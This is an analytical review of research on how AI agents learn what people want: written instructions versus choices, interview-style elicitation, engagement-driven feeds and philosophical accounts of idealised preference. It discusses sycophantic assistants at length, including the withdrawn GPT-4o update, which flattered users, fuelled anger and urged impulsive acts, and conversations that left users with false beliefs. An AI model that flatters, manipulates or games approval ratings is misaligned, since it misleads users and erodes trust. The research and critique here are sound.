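Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested whether an AI agent serves people better when it has their choices or their instructions. Adults in the United States chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs. Two pairs had a fairly obvious better option, five were hard, and six tested for known departures from expected utility. Participants then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose between similar lotteries on their behalf, and could consult their earlier choices as they wrote. Finally, they made 13 new choices without knowing that the researchers would use these to score the agents.

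Participants had a reason to write carefully, because their bonus came from one lottery drawn either from their own new choices or from an agent's choices on their behalf. The researchers excluded people who had pasted in text or written nothing informative, which left 267 participants. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic.

| What the prediction was based on | New choices predicted correctly |
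|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two of the person's easy choices | 68% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from the person's 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to the 13 choices | 75% |

An agent that knew nothing about the person scored 65%. Written instructions raised the score to 71%, and choices raised it to 74%. The three-point difference is less than half a question out of 13, but the gain from choices was one and a half times the gain from instructions. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the hard pairs or from pairs that tested expected utility. Two easy choices weren't enough, presumably because most people choose the same way when one lottery is obviously better.

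Claude's instructions did better than people's own, so a written description can carry nearly all the useful information in the choices. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's. People wrote more about the highest prize and the chance of winning, while Claude wrote more about expected value. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. But some people may have put in little effort, since they could move on after 60 seconds, and others may have written little because they hadn't noticed the pattern in their own choices.

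The choice-based agent had its largest advantage over the instruction-based agent for people who departed from expected utility. For example, someone might prefer $30 for certain to an 80% chance of $40, but prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair divides every chance of winning in the first by four, so switching violates the independence condition. Each participant could show as many as four such effects. Each effect lowered the instruction-based agent's accuracy by 4.1 points and the choice-based agent's by 2.6. The two agents did about equally well for people who showed none.

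The choice-based agent did better for 46% of participants, the instruction-based agent did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants couldn't reliably tell which agent served them better. Excluding ties, 56% asked for the better one, which is not significantly different from guessing. Letting users pick how to communicate their preferences would therefore not have reliably matched them with the better agent.

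Ellis and Huang also gave agents people's instructions and choices together. The two pointed to different lotteries in about a quarter of cases. In those cases, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. They link this difference to training, since Anthropic puts more emphasis on written principles and stated goals, but they compared only two models and didn't test the explanation.

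The instructions were probably the worse guide to what people chose in these cases. Each question had two options, so exactly one agent was right whenever they disagreed. The choice-based agent's three-point lead overall therefore means it was right in about 14 of every 25 disagreements. Yet Claude sided with the instructions twice as often as with the choices.

Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026), in *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, got a similar result with a narrower kind of statement. They asked 50 people which of two emails they would rather have an AI draft, across 750 comparisons, and then asked them to rank four possible reasons. People ranked urgency first, but it had no overall relationship with their choices, and the effort of writing the email mattered most. Weighting the reasons by people's rankings predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, compared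 with 58.9% for equal weights and 61.3% for weights based on behaviour.

Lai and colleagues call this a complete inversion of people's preferences, which seems too strong. People ranked urgency and effort almost equally, with average ranks of 2.06 and 2.18. Urgency may also have mattered in a way that the overall figure doesn't show. Participants tended to want help with urgent emails that were routine but not with urgent emails that were unfamiliar, although this pattern was not statistically significant.

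### What counts as the right answer

These experiments score a prediction as correct if it matches what the person chooses. The term "hypothetical bias" also treats actual choices as the standard, and Murphy and colleagues explicitly assume that real payments measure true value. This assumption is harmless when people choose well, but when they choose badly, an agent scores higher by copying their mistakes.

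Suppose the late-night viewer tells an assistant, "I want to be asleep by eleven." An agent that relies on this instruction and predicts sleep every night will be right on 27% of nights, while one that relies on the viewing record and predicts videos every night will be right on 73%. These accuracy rates would be the same whether the viewer enjoys late nights or feels unable to stop, so they can't show which agent the viewer would be better off with.

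The lottery experiment has the same limit. Suppose someone tells the agent always to take the higher average payment, then breaks that rule in their own new choices. The experiment counts the instruction as wrong. But they may have given it because they know risk makes them nervous and want the agent to be steadier than they are. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that true preferences may be unclear when people are present-biased or give answers that make them look good.

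No other benchmark is neutral either. Asking people afterwards which decision they endorse favours words, because an endorsement is a statement. Researchers could instead use choices people make calmly in advance, but they would have to assume, as with the viewer's phone lock, that the earlier choice is better. They can avoid the dispute by assigning the values themselves, as in the delivery game, but this only tests how well people pass on values they were given, so it doesn't show how well people know their own.

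### Interviews by language models

If people leave things out of their instructions, a machine can ask about them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes about one of three subjects: which articles they would like to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, or which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the group, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for people to judge. Other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and in the article task some labelled existing articles. Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 tried to predict those judgments from their earlier responses. The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of subject and method.

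Interviews led to better predictions than written paragraphs in only six of ten comparisons, or seven when the score also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every subject, although the moral task had too few participants to be sure. Participants generally found interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less.

In the email task, predictions based on the written paragraphs were slightly worse than predictions made with no information. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". The participant probably hadn't thought of universities when writing the rule. An interviewer that asks about a specific ".edu" address can catch the omission before anyone builds the rule into a system. Researchers have since trained models to ask better questions. *Asking Clarifying Questions for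 Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such method, STaR-GATE.

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) went further by trying to help people work out what they think. Participants judged whether a simulated farm worker behaved respectfully while picking apples near other workers' orchards. Each person first judged a few varied examples and gave reasons. A language model then generated hypotheses about which features the person was using, suggested others, and prompted them to explain why each did or didn't matter. Next, the person judged the example for which the system's prediction was least certain. The finished conversation served as the reward function, with a language model using it to classify new behaviour as respectful or not by that person's definition.

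The 21 participants used 12 different features in total, and only two people used the same set. The system classified new behaviour correctly 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that collected verdicts and reasons without the reflective questions. In another study, in which nine people judged moral dilemmas for a self-driving car, the two versions were correct 65% and 53% of the time.

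Collecting more judgments can work better than reflection. With 30 labelled examples from each person, a small neural network reached only 59% on the farm task, but it reached 79% on the car dilemmas, well above the reflective system. The network needed more examples, but at the pace participants worked, labelling 30 car dilemmas would take about seven minutes, while the conversation took more than 18. Reflection seems more worthwhile for a vague idea such as respect than for dilemmas that a short list of features can describe.

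### When the interviewer shapes the answer

Several people in the farm study changed their definition of respect after the system suggested features they hadn't considered. Blair and colleagues regard this as a benefit, and it may be one if the suggestion reminded people of something they care about. But participants labelled the test examples after the conversation, so part of the system's advantage could come from having changed the definition it then had to predict. The version without reflective questions had no access to people's reasons for the change.

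Li and colleagues checked for such influence by comparing the judgments of people GPT-4 had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph. About the same proportion of each group said yes to each test question, which suggests that the interviews didn't shift answers in one general direction. They could still have influenced individuals, because the proportions can stay the same if some people become stricter and others more lenient.

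The risk may be greatest for questions about values. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) measured how far language models' advice leans towards the models' own opinions. It found that the lean was strongest on moral questions and weakest on public policy, where the advice mostly followed the user's leaning. The study tested advice rather than interviews, but an interviewer that proposes considerations is also giving some advice. A developer could measure the effect by randomly varying which considerations the interviewer proposes. If people's final answers depend heavily on which ones they saw, the interview is producing preferences as well as recording them.

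### Correcting what a machine infers from choices

A person can also use words to correct what a machine has inferred from their choices. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas address the problem that two options usually differ in many ways at once. If a viewer picks a long documentary over a short comedy, they may like documentaries, dislike that comedian or want something long. The system asks a language model why someone might choose each option in many pairs, then condenses the reasons into about ten dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. After each choice, it shows the person what it would infer, for instance that they love highly emotional films, and lets them remove or change the inference.

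The system then looks for preference weights θ that minimise

−Σ log P(choices | θ) + (λ/2)‖θ‖² + (μ/2)‖θ − θ̄‖².

The first term favours weights that explain the choices under the Bradley-Terry model. The λ term keeps the weights small, and the μ term pulls them towards θ̄, which summarises what the person said about the inferences. In experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, using this feedback improved predictions of choices the system hadn't seen.

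The weight μ sets how much words count relative to choices, and it can change what an assistant does. The viewer's choices in the evening imply that they value watching 1 unit more than sleep, but their answers in the morning imply that they value sleep about 2.2 units more than watching. With 100 evenings on record, the formula favours watching if μ is below about 10 and sleep if it is above that. A designer who picks the μ that best predicts later evenings will choose a low value, because the viewer will keep watching. Claude and GPT-5.4 also weigh words against choices when the two conflict, but nobody set that weight openly, and users can't inspect it.

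### Where words should do better, and where choices should

None of these experiments involved a rare or irreversible decision. The lottery test was particularly well suited to learning from choices, because most of the new pairs were slightly altered copies of earlier ones. A few choices reveal a lot about nearly identical choices, but someone deciding whether to have a risky operation may never have faced anything similar.

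Words should therefore be more useful than choices when there is no relevant record of choices, or when creating one would be too harmful. An assistant can learn from a bad choice of film when the viewer switches it off, but if it sold someone's house to find out whether they wanted to sell, it would learn the answer too late. Words can also cover situations that haven't arisen. For example, someone can ask the assistant to let their sister's calls through at night before she has ever called that late.

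People's words are also less reliable in new situations, which they may not have thought about, as with the ".edu" address. Ellis and Huang give the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover. The agent should have shown the traveller the itinerary before buying the ticket. Statements about specific cases also seem more informative than general ones. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people's broad priorities for AI responses did little to predict which concrete features they rated highly, whereas their requests for shorter or longer answers matched how they rated length.

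Choices should be better evidence of preferences than words when people decide often, see the results soon, and can't easily describe the trade-off. Few taxi drivers could say how many extra minutes they would drive to avoid a left turn, but a few hundred trips can show it. A viewer's watch history is similarly good evidence of which videos they like, since a dull video is obvious within minutes. It is weaker evidence of whether they should be watching at midnight, because they don't feel the effects until the next morning.

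## What happens when a system is trained on what users approve of or keep using?

A company that can't interview each of its millions of users about what they want can instead measure how long they stay and how often they press a thumbs-up button, then change the product to raise those numbers. Both measures roughly match what users want much of the time, because people tend to leave a dull video and mark down a useless answer. But a system trained to raise a measure will also exploit cases where the measure rises but the user gains nothing. There may be many such cases when the system can choose from millions of videos or write any reply.

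### Two selves and one viewing record

Suppose a party guest eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host might think the guest wants more and refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping that the host will move it out of reach. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) uses this example to introduce a model in which a person has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If a video appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. It also decides whether to open a video app at all, knowing that the impulsive self may stay too long.

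Let v be the average value of a clip to the reflective self while it is still interested, and W the value of spending that time on something else. After each clip, the reflective self wants another with probability q, and the impulsive self insists on another with probability p. The average number of clips in a visit is

1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

The first term counts clips until the reflective self has had enough, and the second counts those the impulsive self adds afterwards. The added clips cost time and bring the reflective self nothing, so the average value of a visit is

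(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If this is negative, the person stays away. Suppose the late-night viewer has v = 1.5, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0, and the video service then changes its clips.

| Change | Average clips per visit | Value of a visit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 |
| The clips hold the reflective self's interest for longer (q = 6/7) | 7 | 3.5 |
| The clips are harder to stop watching (p = 2/3) | 7 | 0.5 |
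| The clips are harder still to stop watching (p = 3/4) | 0 | 0 |

If a service records only the length of visits, a rise from five clips to seven looks the same whether the viewer has gained or lost. If the service keeps raising p by making clips harder to stop watching, viewing time rises until p reaches 5/7, when a visit is worth nothing to the viewer. Beyond that point the viewer abruptly quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p changes, visits are always longest when they leave the user with no net benefit.

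More engagement can also mean more welfare. When p is 0, people stay longer only because they are getting more out of it. Clips that are harder to stop may also be more enjoyable. If v rises by 0.8 times p, increasing p from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the viewer's visit from five clips to six and raises its value from 2.5 to 3.5. Raising p further to 0.8 lengthens the visit to nine clips but lowers its value to 1.7. The service would have to know how high p was to tell whether longer visits made viewers better off.

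The service in this model has no profit motive and is trying to make users happy. A browser plug-in that reordered the feed on the viewer's behalf would make the same mistake if it had only the same record. The result depends on Kleinberg and colleagues' normative assumption that the reflective self's preferences are the person's actual ones. The present-bias calculation similarly treated extra weight on tonight as an error. Someone who thinks the impulsive self's enjoyment also counts would value the extra clips more highly.

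### The effort of steering a feed

Users can try to correct the system by ignoring what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how far ahead users must think for this to be worthwhile. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. The listener's reflective self decides whether to play a recommendation, and the impulsive self decides how long to keep listening. Because the singer keeps people listening longer, a service that maximises listening time will recommend the singer.

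The listener can refuse those songs, but loses whatever pleasure they would have brought in the meantime. When too few users share the listener's taste for a slight reluctance to change the recommendations, refusing pays off only if

1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a),

where r_b is the reward from calm music, r_a is the reward from the singer and γ is the listener's discount factor for each recommendation. The left side is roughly how many recommendations ahead the listener takes into account. If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the listener must look more than five recommendations ahead, and if the singer is worth 9.5, more than 20. A listener who looks less far ahead accepts the singer every time, which gives the service no reason to change.

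A button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. Suppose pressing it reduces the listener's reward by 1 and the singer keeps the listener playing music for twice as long as calm music does. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5, because the listener can express a preference without refusing every song. Shirali assumes that users know exactly how rewarding each option is and that the service knows how each type of user behaves. Real users may find steering harder, especially if they realize only at the end of the day that the singer kept them from an afternoon's work.

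### Twitter's ranking and what its users said

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested Twitter's engagement-based algorithm against what users said they wanted. It compared the tweets the algorithm selected with a timeline that put the newest tweets first. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged tweets and more hostility towards political opponents, and users said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side. Users didn't prefer the political tweets the algorithm picked for them.

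Users judged the content itself, so this is more direct evidence of what they want than a change in viewing time. By their own account, the ranking served them poorly on politics. The study doesn't show whether another feed would have made them happier overall, and a user who says they dislike angry tweets may still open the app because of them.

Milli and colleagues also explored ranking tweets by users' stated preferences. This reduced angry, partisan and hostile content, but it may also have shown people more tweets that supported their existing views. Such a ranking may accurately reflect what users want, since someone can sincerely prefer to read people they agree with. Showing more of these tweets is a drawback if the same user also wants to be well informed, or if we care about how citizens understand each other. Asking people about one tweet at a time does not show how they would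 weigh these aims.

### The GPT-4o update

Chatbot developers collect data on both usage and explicit approval. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the cost of accuracy or good advice. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

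OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The company trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

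A small shift in weight can be enough to make training favour flattery over honesty. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 1 and a flattering reply 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0 and 1. With all the weight on the primary signal, training favours the honest reply. If the thumbs signal gets 30% of the weight, the honest reply scores 0.70 and the flattering one 0.72, so training favours flattery even though the primary signal still has most of the weight.

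OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of evidence. The company gave the model to a small number of users, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage suggested that they liked it. Its automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

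OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and didn't separate the effect of the thumbs signal from those of the other changes. Still, the case shows that users can give a model favourable ratings even when it behaves in ways the developer rejects after looking at the conversations. A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply at the time. They may have wanted flattery, or wanted an honest opinion and thought they had received one.

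### What people compare flattery with

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Compared with the other group, those who talked to the sycophantic version rated its responses 9% higher, trusted it 8 to 9% more, and rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. On a seven-point scale, they were also about one point more convinced that they had been in the right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were in the same direction in a second experiment, in which 804 people read scenarios.

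How strongly people prefer the sycophantic version depends on what it is compared with. Cheng and colleagues told the sycophantic version to treat the person's actions as justified and the other version to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The result may therefore reflect people's dislike of condemnation as much as their taste for flattery. Nobody could check who had been at fault in the live conversations, so some of the people who became more confident may have been right.

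Participants called the sycophantic assistant objective or fair about as often as the other one. Anyone who wanted an impartial view would have rated the sycophantic one highly by mistake. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people's preferences might change if they recognized the sycophancy, but didn't test this.

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes a study in which 500 people had a short conversation about a personal situation with each of three unlabelled assistants. One assistant was sycophantic, one was neutral and one challenged the user's views. Participants then chose which they would most want to continue talking to. The sycophantic assistant received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third or so expected by chance.

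People who chose it were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. This makes it harder to dismiss their choice as a mistake. Someone who has had a bad day may want to feel understood and know which assistant provides that. But they chose after only three exchanges with each assistant, so their choice is weak evidence of what people would want over months of use.

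Some downsides may appear later. In another of the studies, 1,364 people either talked to one type of assistant over three weeks or had no assistant. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, although the two groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The difference is small and came from an exploratory measure. But if it is real, someone choosing between assistants after three exchanges would have no way to take such an effect into account.

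### Accuracy and approval

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Naveed and Fain used instructions to make one language model objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these three versions with the model's ordinary behaviour. All four were about equally accurate on neutral general-knowledge questions, at 53 to 54%.

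The assistants differed when a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong or alternative answer. The objective assistant ended up with the correct answer 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic one 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet when 200 people discussed policy questions with the assistants, they rated the objective one lowest for satisfaction and respect. Its average satisfaction score was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary assistant, and its average trust score was 3.73, compared with 4.26.

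Naveed and Fain point out that this doesn't show a preference for wrong answers. They measured accuracy on factual questions and satisfaction in discussions of opinions, so participants never saw the assistants' factual mistakes. The objective assistant may also have seemed colder. A person can want an assistant that maintains its position and still be annoyed by how it does so, and a satisfaction score combines both reactions.

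In a separate study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them after feedback from one of the assistants. Those with the objective assistant added more words than those with the mildly sycophantic one, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ detectably between the four groups. The emails were short complaints to a shop and a property manager, so there may have been little room for better feedback to improve them. A developer who saw only these results would have a reason to keep the more popular assistant, and would discover the difference in accuracy only by testing for it.

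### High ratings for conversations people may regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They measured what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead a user to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that didn't fit their values. The most common severe form, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

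In a separate set of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This held for distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions, and the pattern was similar across subjects such as relationships and health.

When there were signs that harm had actually occurred, ratings depended on the type of harm. Conversations with signs of harmful actions or value judgments had much lower ratings than average. Some users, for example, had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But conversations in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs, including elaborate conspiracy theories, still had higher ratings than average. Most of these users kept their new beliefs, so they had no reason to complain.

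These data are good evidence of what users approve of but weaker evidence of what they want. Only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. A user who asks Claude to write a difficult message may want exactly that, and Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings could reflect a lasting human desire to defer. Interactions with the potential for harm may not have caused any, and many of these users may have had no regrets.

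A reward model doesn't necessarily reproduce this pattern in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best. Selecting more strongly for high-scoring replies didn't change the share of disempowering ones by much. The reward model didn't score such replies as highly as the thumbs data would suggest, but it didn't reliably penalise them either.

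### Agreeable advice that helped

An assistant can lean towards the user's view and still tell them something useful. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, estimating taxes and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Then they either decided alone, talked to an ordinary chatbot, or talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

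The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Its advice brought the decisions of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected such advice to push them further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot removed the convergence but didn't push people significantly further apart than if they had decided alone.

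Participants also liked the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less, rating it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one on a five-point scale. They were 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a marginally significant difference. Their request had a small chance of determining which chatbot they got later, so the choice was not purely hypothetical. People also did not tend to ask for AI help on the tasks where it did the least to make decisions converge.

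This study comes closest to measuring whether people got what they wanted, at least on the tasks that paid a bonus for a correct answer, where we can assume they wanted to be right. Decisions about taste or morality had no such standard. The conversations left people more confident in those decisions, but that confidence could have come from good advice or from flattery.

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different degrees of agreement. People preferred a sycophantic assistant to one that condemned them or stayed neutral. But neither Conlon and Schwardmann nor Naveed and Fain found that people preferred an assistant more sycophantic than an ordinary one. Approval seems to rise with agreement up to about the ordinary level and then flatten or fall. If so, training on approval would tend to keep assistants agreeable without making them steadily more so.

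That would be reassuring for someone who wants a tax estimate, but less so for someone who asks whether their family is plotting against them. Conlon and Schwardmann say that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identities are at stake, and their tasks involved no personal relationships. The GPT-4o update is also a reason not to rely on users' tastes to limit sycophancy, since OpenAI's test users seemed to like the version that the company later withdrew.

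### What developers have changed

OpenAI said in its first account of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it collected and used feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also planned to let users choose from several default personalities. A few days later, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems even when user tests looked good. It still considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down data often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Neither account states how heavily user feedback was weighted in training before or after the change.

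Developers train on more than user approval. Sharma and colleagues describe a shift towards training on examples generated from written principles for a model's behaviour, though they say human feedback still plays a central role.

So far these changes have not made ordinary assistants clearly less agreeable. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including leading models available in September 2026. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance has shown no significant trend since 2024. The test measures everyday one-sidedness in a first reply, so it could miss progress on rarer and worse behaviour, such as encouraging a delusion over a long conversation.

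Letting users choose a personality looks like the least likely of OpenAI's remedies to reduce sycophancy, because most people in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues chose the sycophantic assistant. Blocking a release based on expert testers' judgment could work, but it replaces users' approval with the developer's view of what is good for them.

Measuring satisfaction later should help when people come to regret what they did. If the late-night viewer asks a chatbot whether to watch another episode and it replies "you've earned it", the viewer may give a thumbs-up at midnight but a thumbs-down the next morning. A later rating won't help if the user has adopted a false belief and never discovers the mistake, or if the system has changed what the user wants in the meantime.

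## Which preferences count when they are mistaken or changing?

People often choose or ask for something because they have a fact wrong. A viewer who stays up late because they underestimate how often late nights lead to tired mornings would go to bed if they knew the truth, so it is natural to say that they really want to sleep. On this view, what counts is the person's idealised preference, meaning what they would want after specified corrections, such as fuller information or clearer thought.

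### The better-informed self

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. He wanted social policy to satisfy true preferences, except those based on malice or envy.

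Two years later the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires, which he called cognitive psychotherapy. The person pictures the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly, at the moments when they matter, and a desire is rational if it persists. Nobody may praise, blame or persuade the person during the test, so that any change comes from the information alone. The viewer would picture the next morning each time an episode ended and see whether they still wanted another.

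An informed person's preferences for themselves can be a poor guide for someone less informed. A viewer with perfect self-control has no use for an app that locks the phone, but might well advise their actual self to install one. Peter Railton's 1986 version therefore asks what a fully informed and clear-thinking self would want the actual self to want. Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids.

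### Why the better-informed self may not speak for the person

Lonnie needs only one fact, but someone choosing between careers would need to know what each kind of life is like. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a person who could fully appreciate every life open to them would need a very different personality, and it is unclear why that person's wishes should bind the original. David Sobel suggested in 1994 that a vastly improved self might look on our lives as we look on life after a severe brain injury, and might even advise that we would be better off dead.

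Railton's two-step version helps because the advice is meant to suit the actual person. But an adviser who despises that person's life may still give terrible advice. We could require the adviser to care about the person's good, but the theory was supposed to explain what that good is.

Sobel also argued that no order of experiences is privileged. Someone who tries life in a monastery after years in a nightclub will experience it differently from someone who does the reverse. Some lives can't be sampled this way, because part of what it is like to grow up in a closed religious community is not knowing the alternatives. Sobel considered erasing the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but doubted that this would produce a single authoritative judgment.

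The result can depend on how the facts are presented as well as on their order. In 1988 David Velleman objected to Brandt's test because people can represent the same fact vividly in many ways, each with a different effect on what they want. The viewer might see a chart of lost sleep or a film of themselves nodding off in a meeting. Both are accurate, and requiring "full information" doesn't determine which to use.

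One reply is to run the procedure in many ways and keep only the preferences that every version produces. This would probably settle Lonnie's case, but it would help less with a choice between ten careers. Someone could sample the careers in more than 3.6 million orders, and the method could leave most of them unranked. Another reply is to correct only the facts that bear on the decision at hand. The viewer who knows how tired they will be is still recognisably the same person.

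David Enoch asked in 2005 why anyone who thinks that wanting things makes them good should appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions, rather than what they actually want. Good light helps us judge a colour because the colour is already there, but on this theory there is no value independent of desire for the idealised person to see more clearly. Sobel replied in 2009 that people want an option as they imagine it, so informing them ensures that their desire is for the option as it really is. I see no problem with this reply in Lonnie's case.

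The reply justifies telling him about the milk, but gives less reason to make him kinder or more patient before asking what he wants.

### Choices made under approved conditions

Economists have tried to correct for mistakes without asking what an idealized version of the person would want. In 2009 Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed ranking options by a person's actual choices, excluding those made under suspect conditions. One of their examples is an American visitor to London who looks left before stepping into traffic coming from the right. The visitor knows which side people drive on and doesn't want to be hit, so stepping out shows a failure of attention.

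A choice situation, in their framework, consists of a menu X and a condition d, such as the time of day or the order in which options appear. If C(X, d) is the set of options the person is willing to choose there, then x ranks above y when

y is not in C(X, d) for any approved situation where both x and y are available.

The ranking can't be circular if the approved situations include every menu. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, a person offered all three couldn't choose any of them.

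Suppose the viewer always plays one more episode when the phone is by the bed, always goes to sleep when it is in the kitchen, and never stays up until four if either alternative is available. Both alternatives then rank above staying up until four, but neither ranks above the other. To rank one above the other, someone has to disqualify either the bedroom choices or the kitchen choices. The rule also gives no ranking between the two if the viewer sleeps on 27% of nights and watches on the rest under the same conditions.

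Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure well-being when people choose inconsistently. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that much of the field implicitly assumes an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Economists "purify" the choices by removing the distortion, but Infante and colleagues point out that psychology offers no evidence of such an agent.

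In one thought experiment, a cafeteria customer has ordinary human feelings but flawless reasoning. The customer wants cake more when the cake is at the front of the display, and fruit more when the fruit is at the front. No mistake in reasoning causes the difference, so correcting mistakes wouldn't reveal which one the customer truly prefers.

This objection applies to the present-bias models, in which the extra weight on tonight counts as an error. It has less force against Bernheim and Rangel, who can leave cake and fruit unranked. Bernheim argued in 2016 that a choice can deserve respect even if the person forms a judgment while making it, as long as they understand the options. That condition is a good reason to set aside the visitor's step into traffic, but it doesn't help decide between the bedroom and the kitchen.

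### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed an idealised preference as the goal for a superintelligent AI. It starts from an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

The AI would first model each person's mind in detail, then work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. The AI finds that his real motive is hatred, that he believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he would be horrified by the plan if the hatred faded. Yudkowsky would not count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

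The AI also measures how far it can trust each extrapolation, using spread (how unpredictable the result is), muddle (how much it contradicts itself) and distance (how hard it would be to explain to the present person). Next, the AI looks for agreement across humanity. A strong and clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%. Finally, it acts where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leaves options open where they don't. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should call a programmer or shut down safely.

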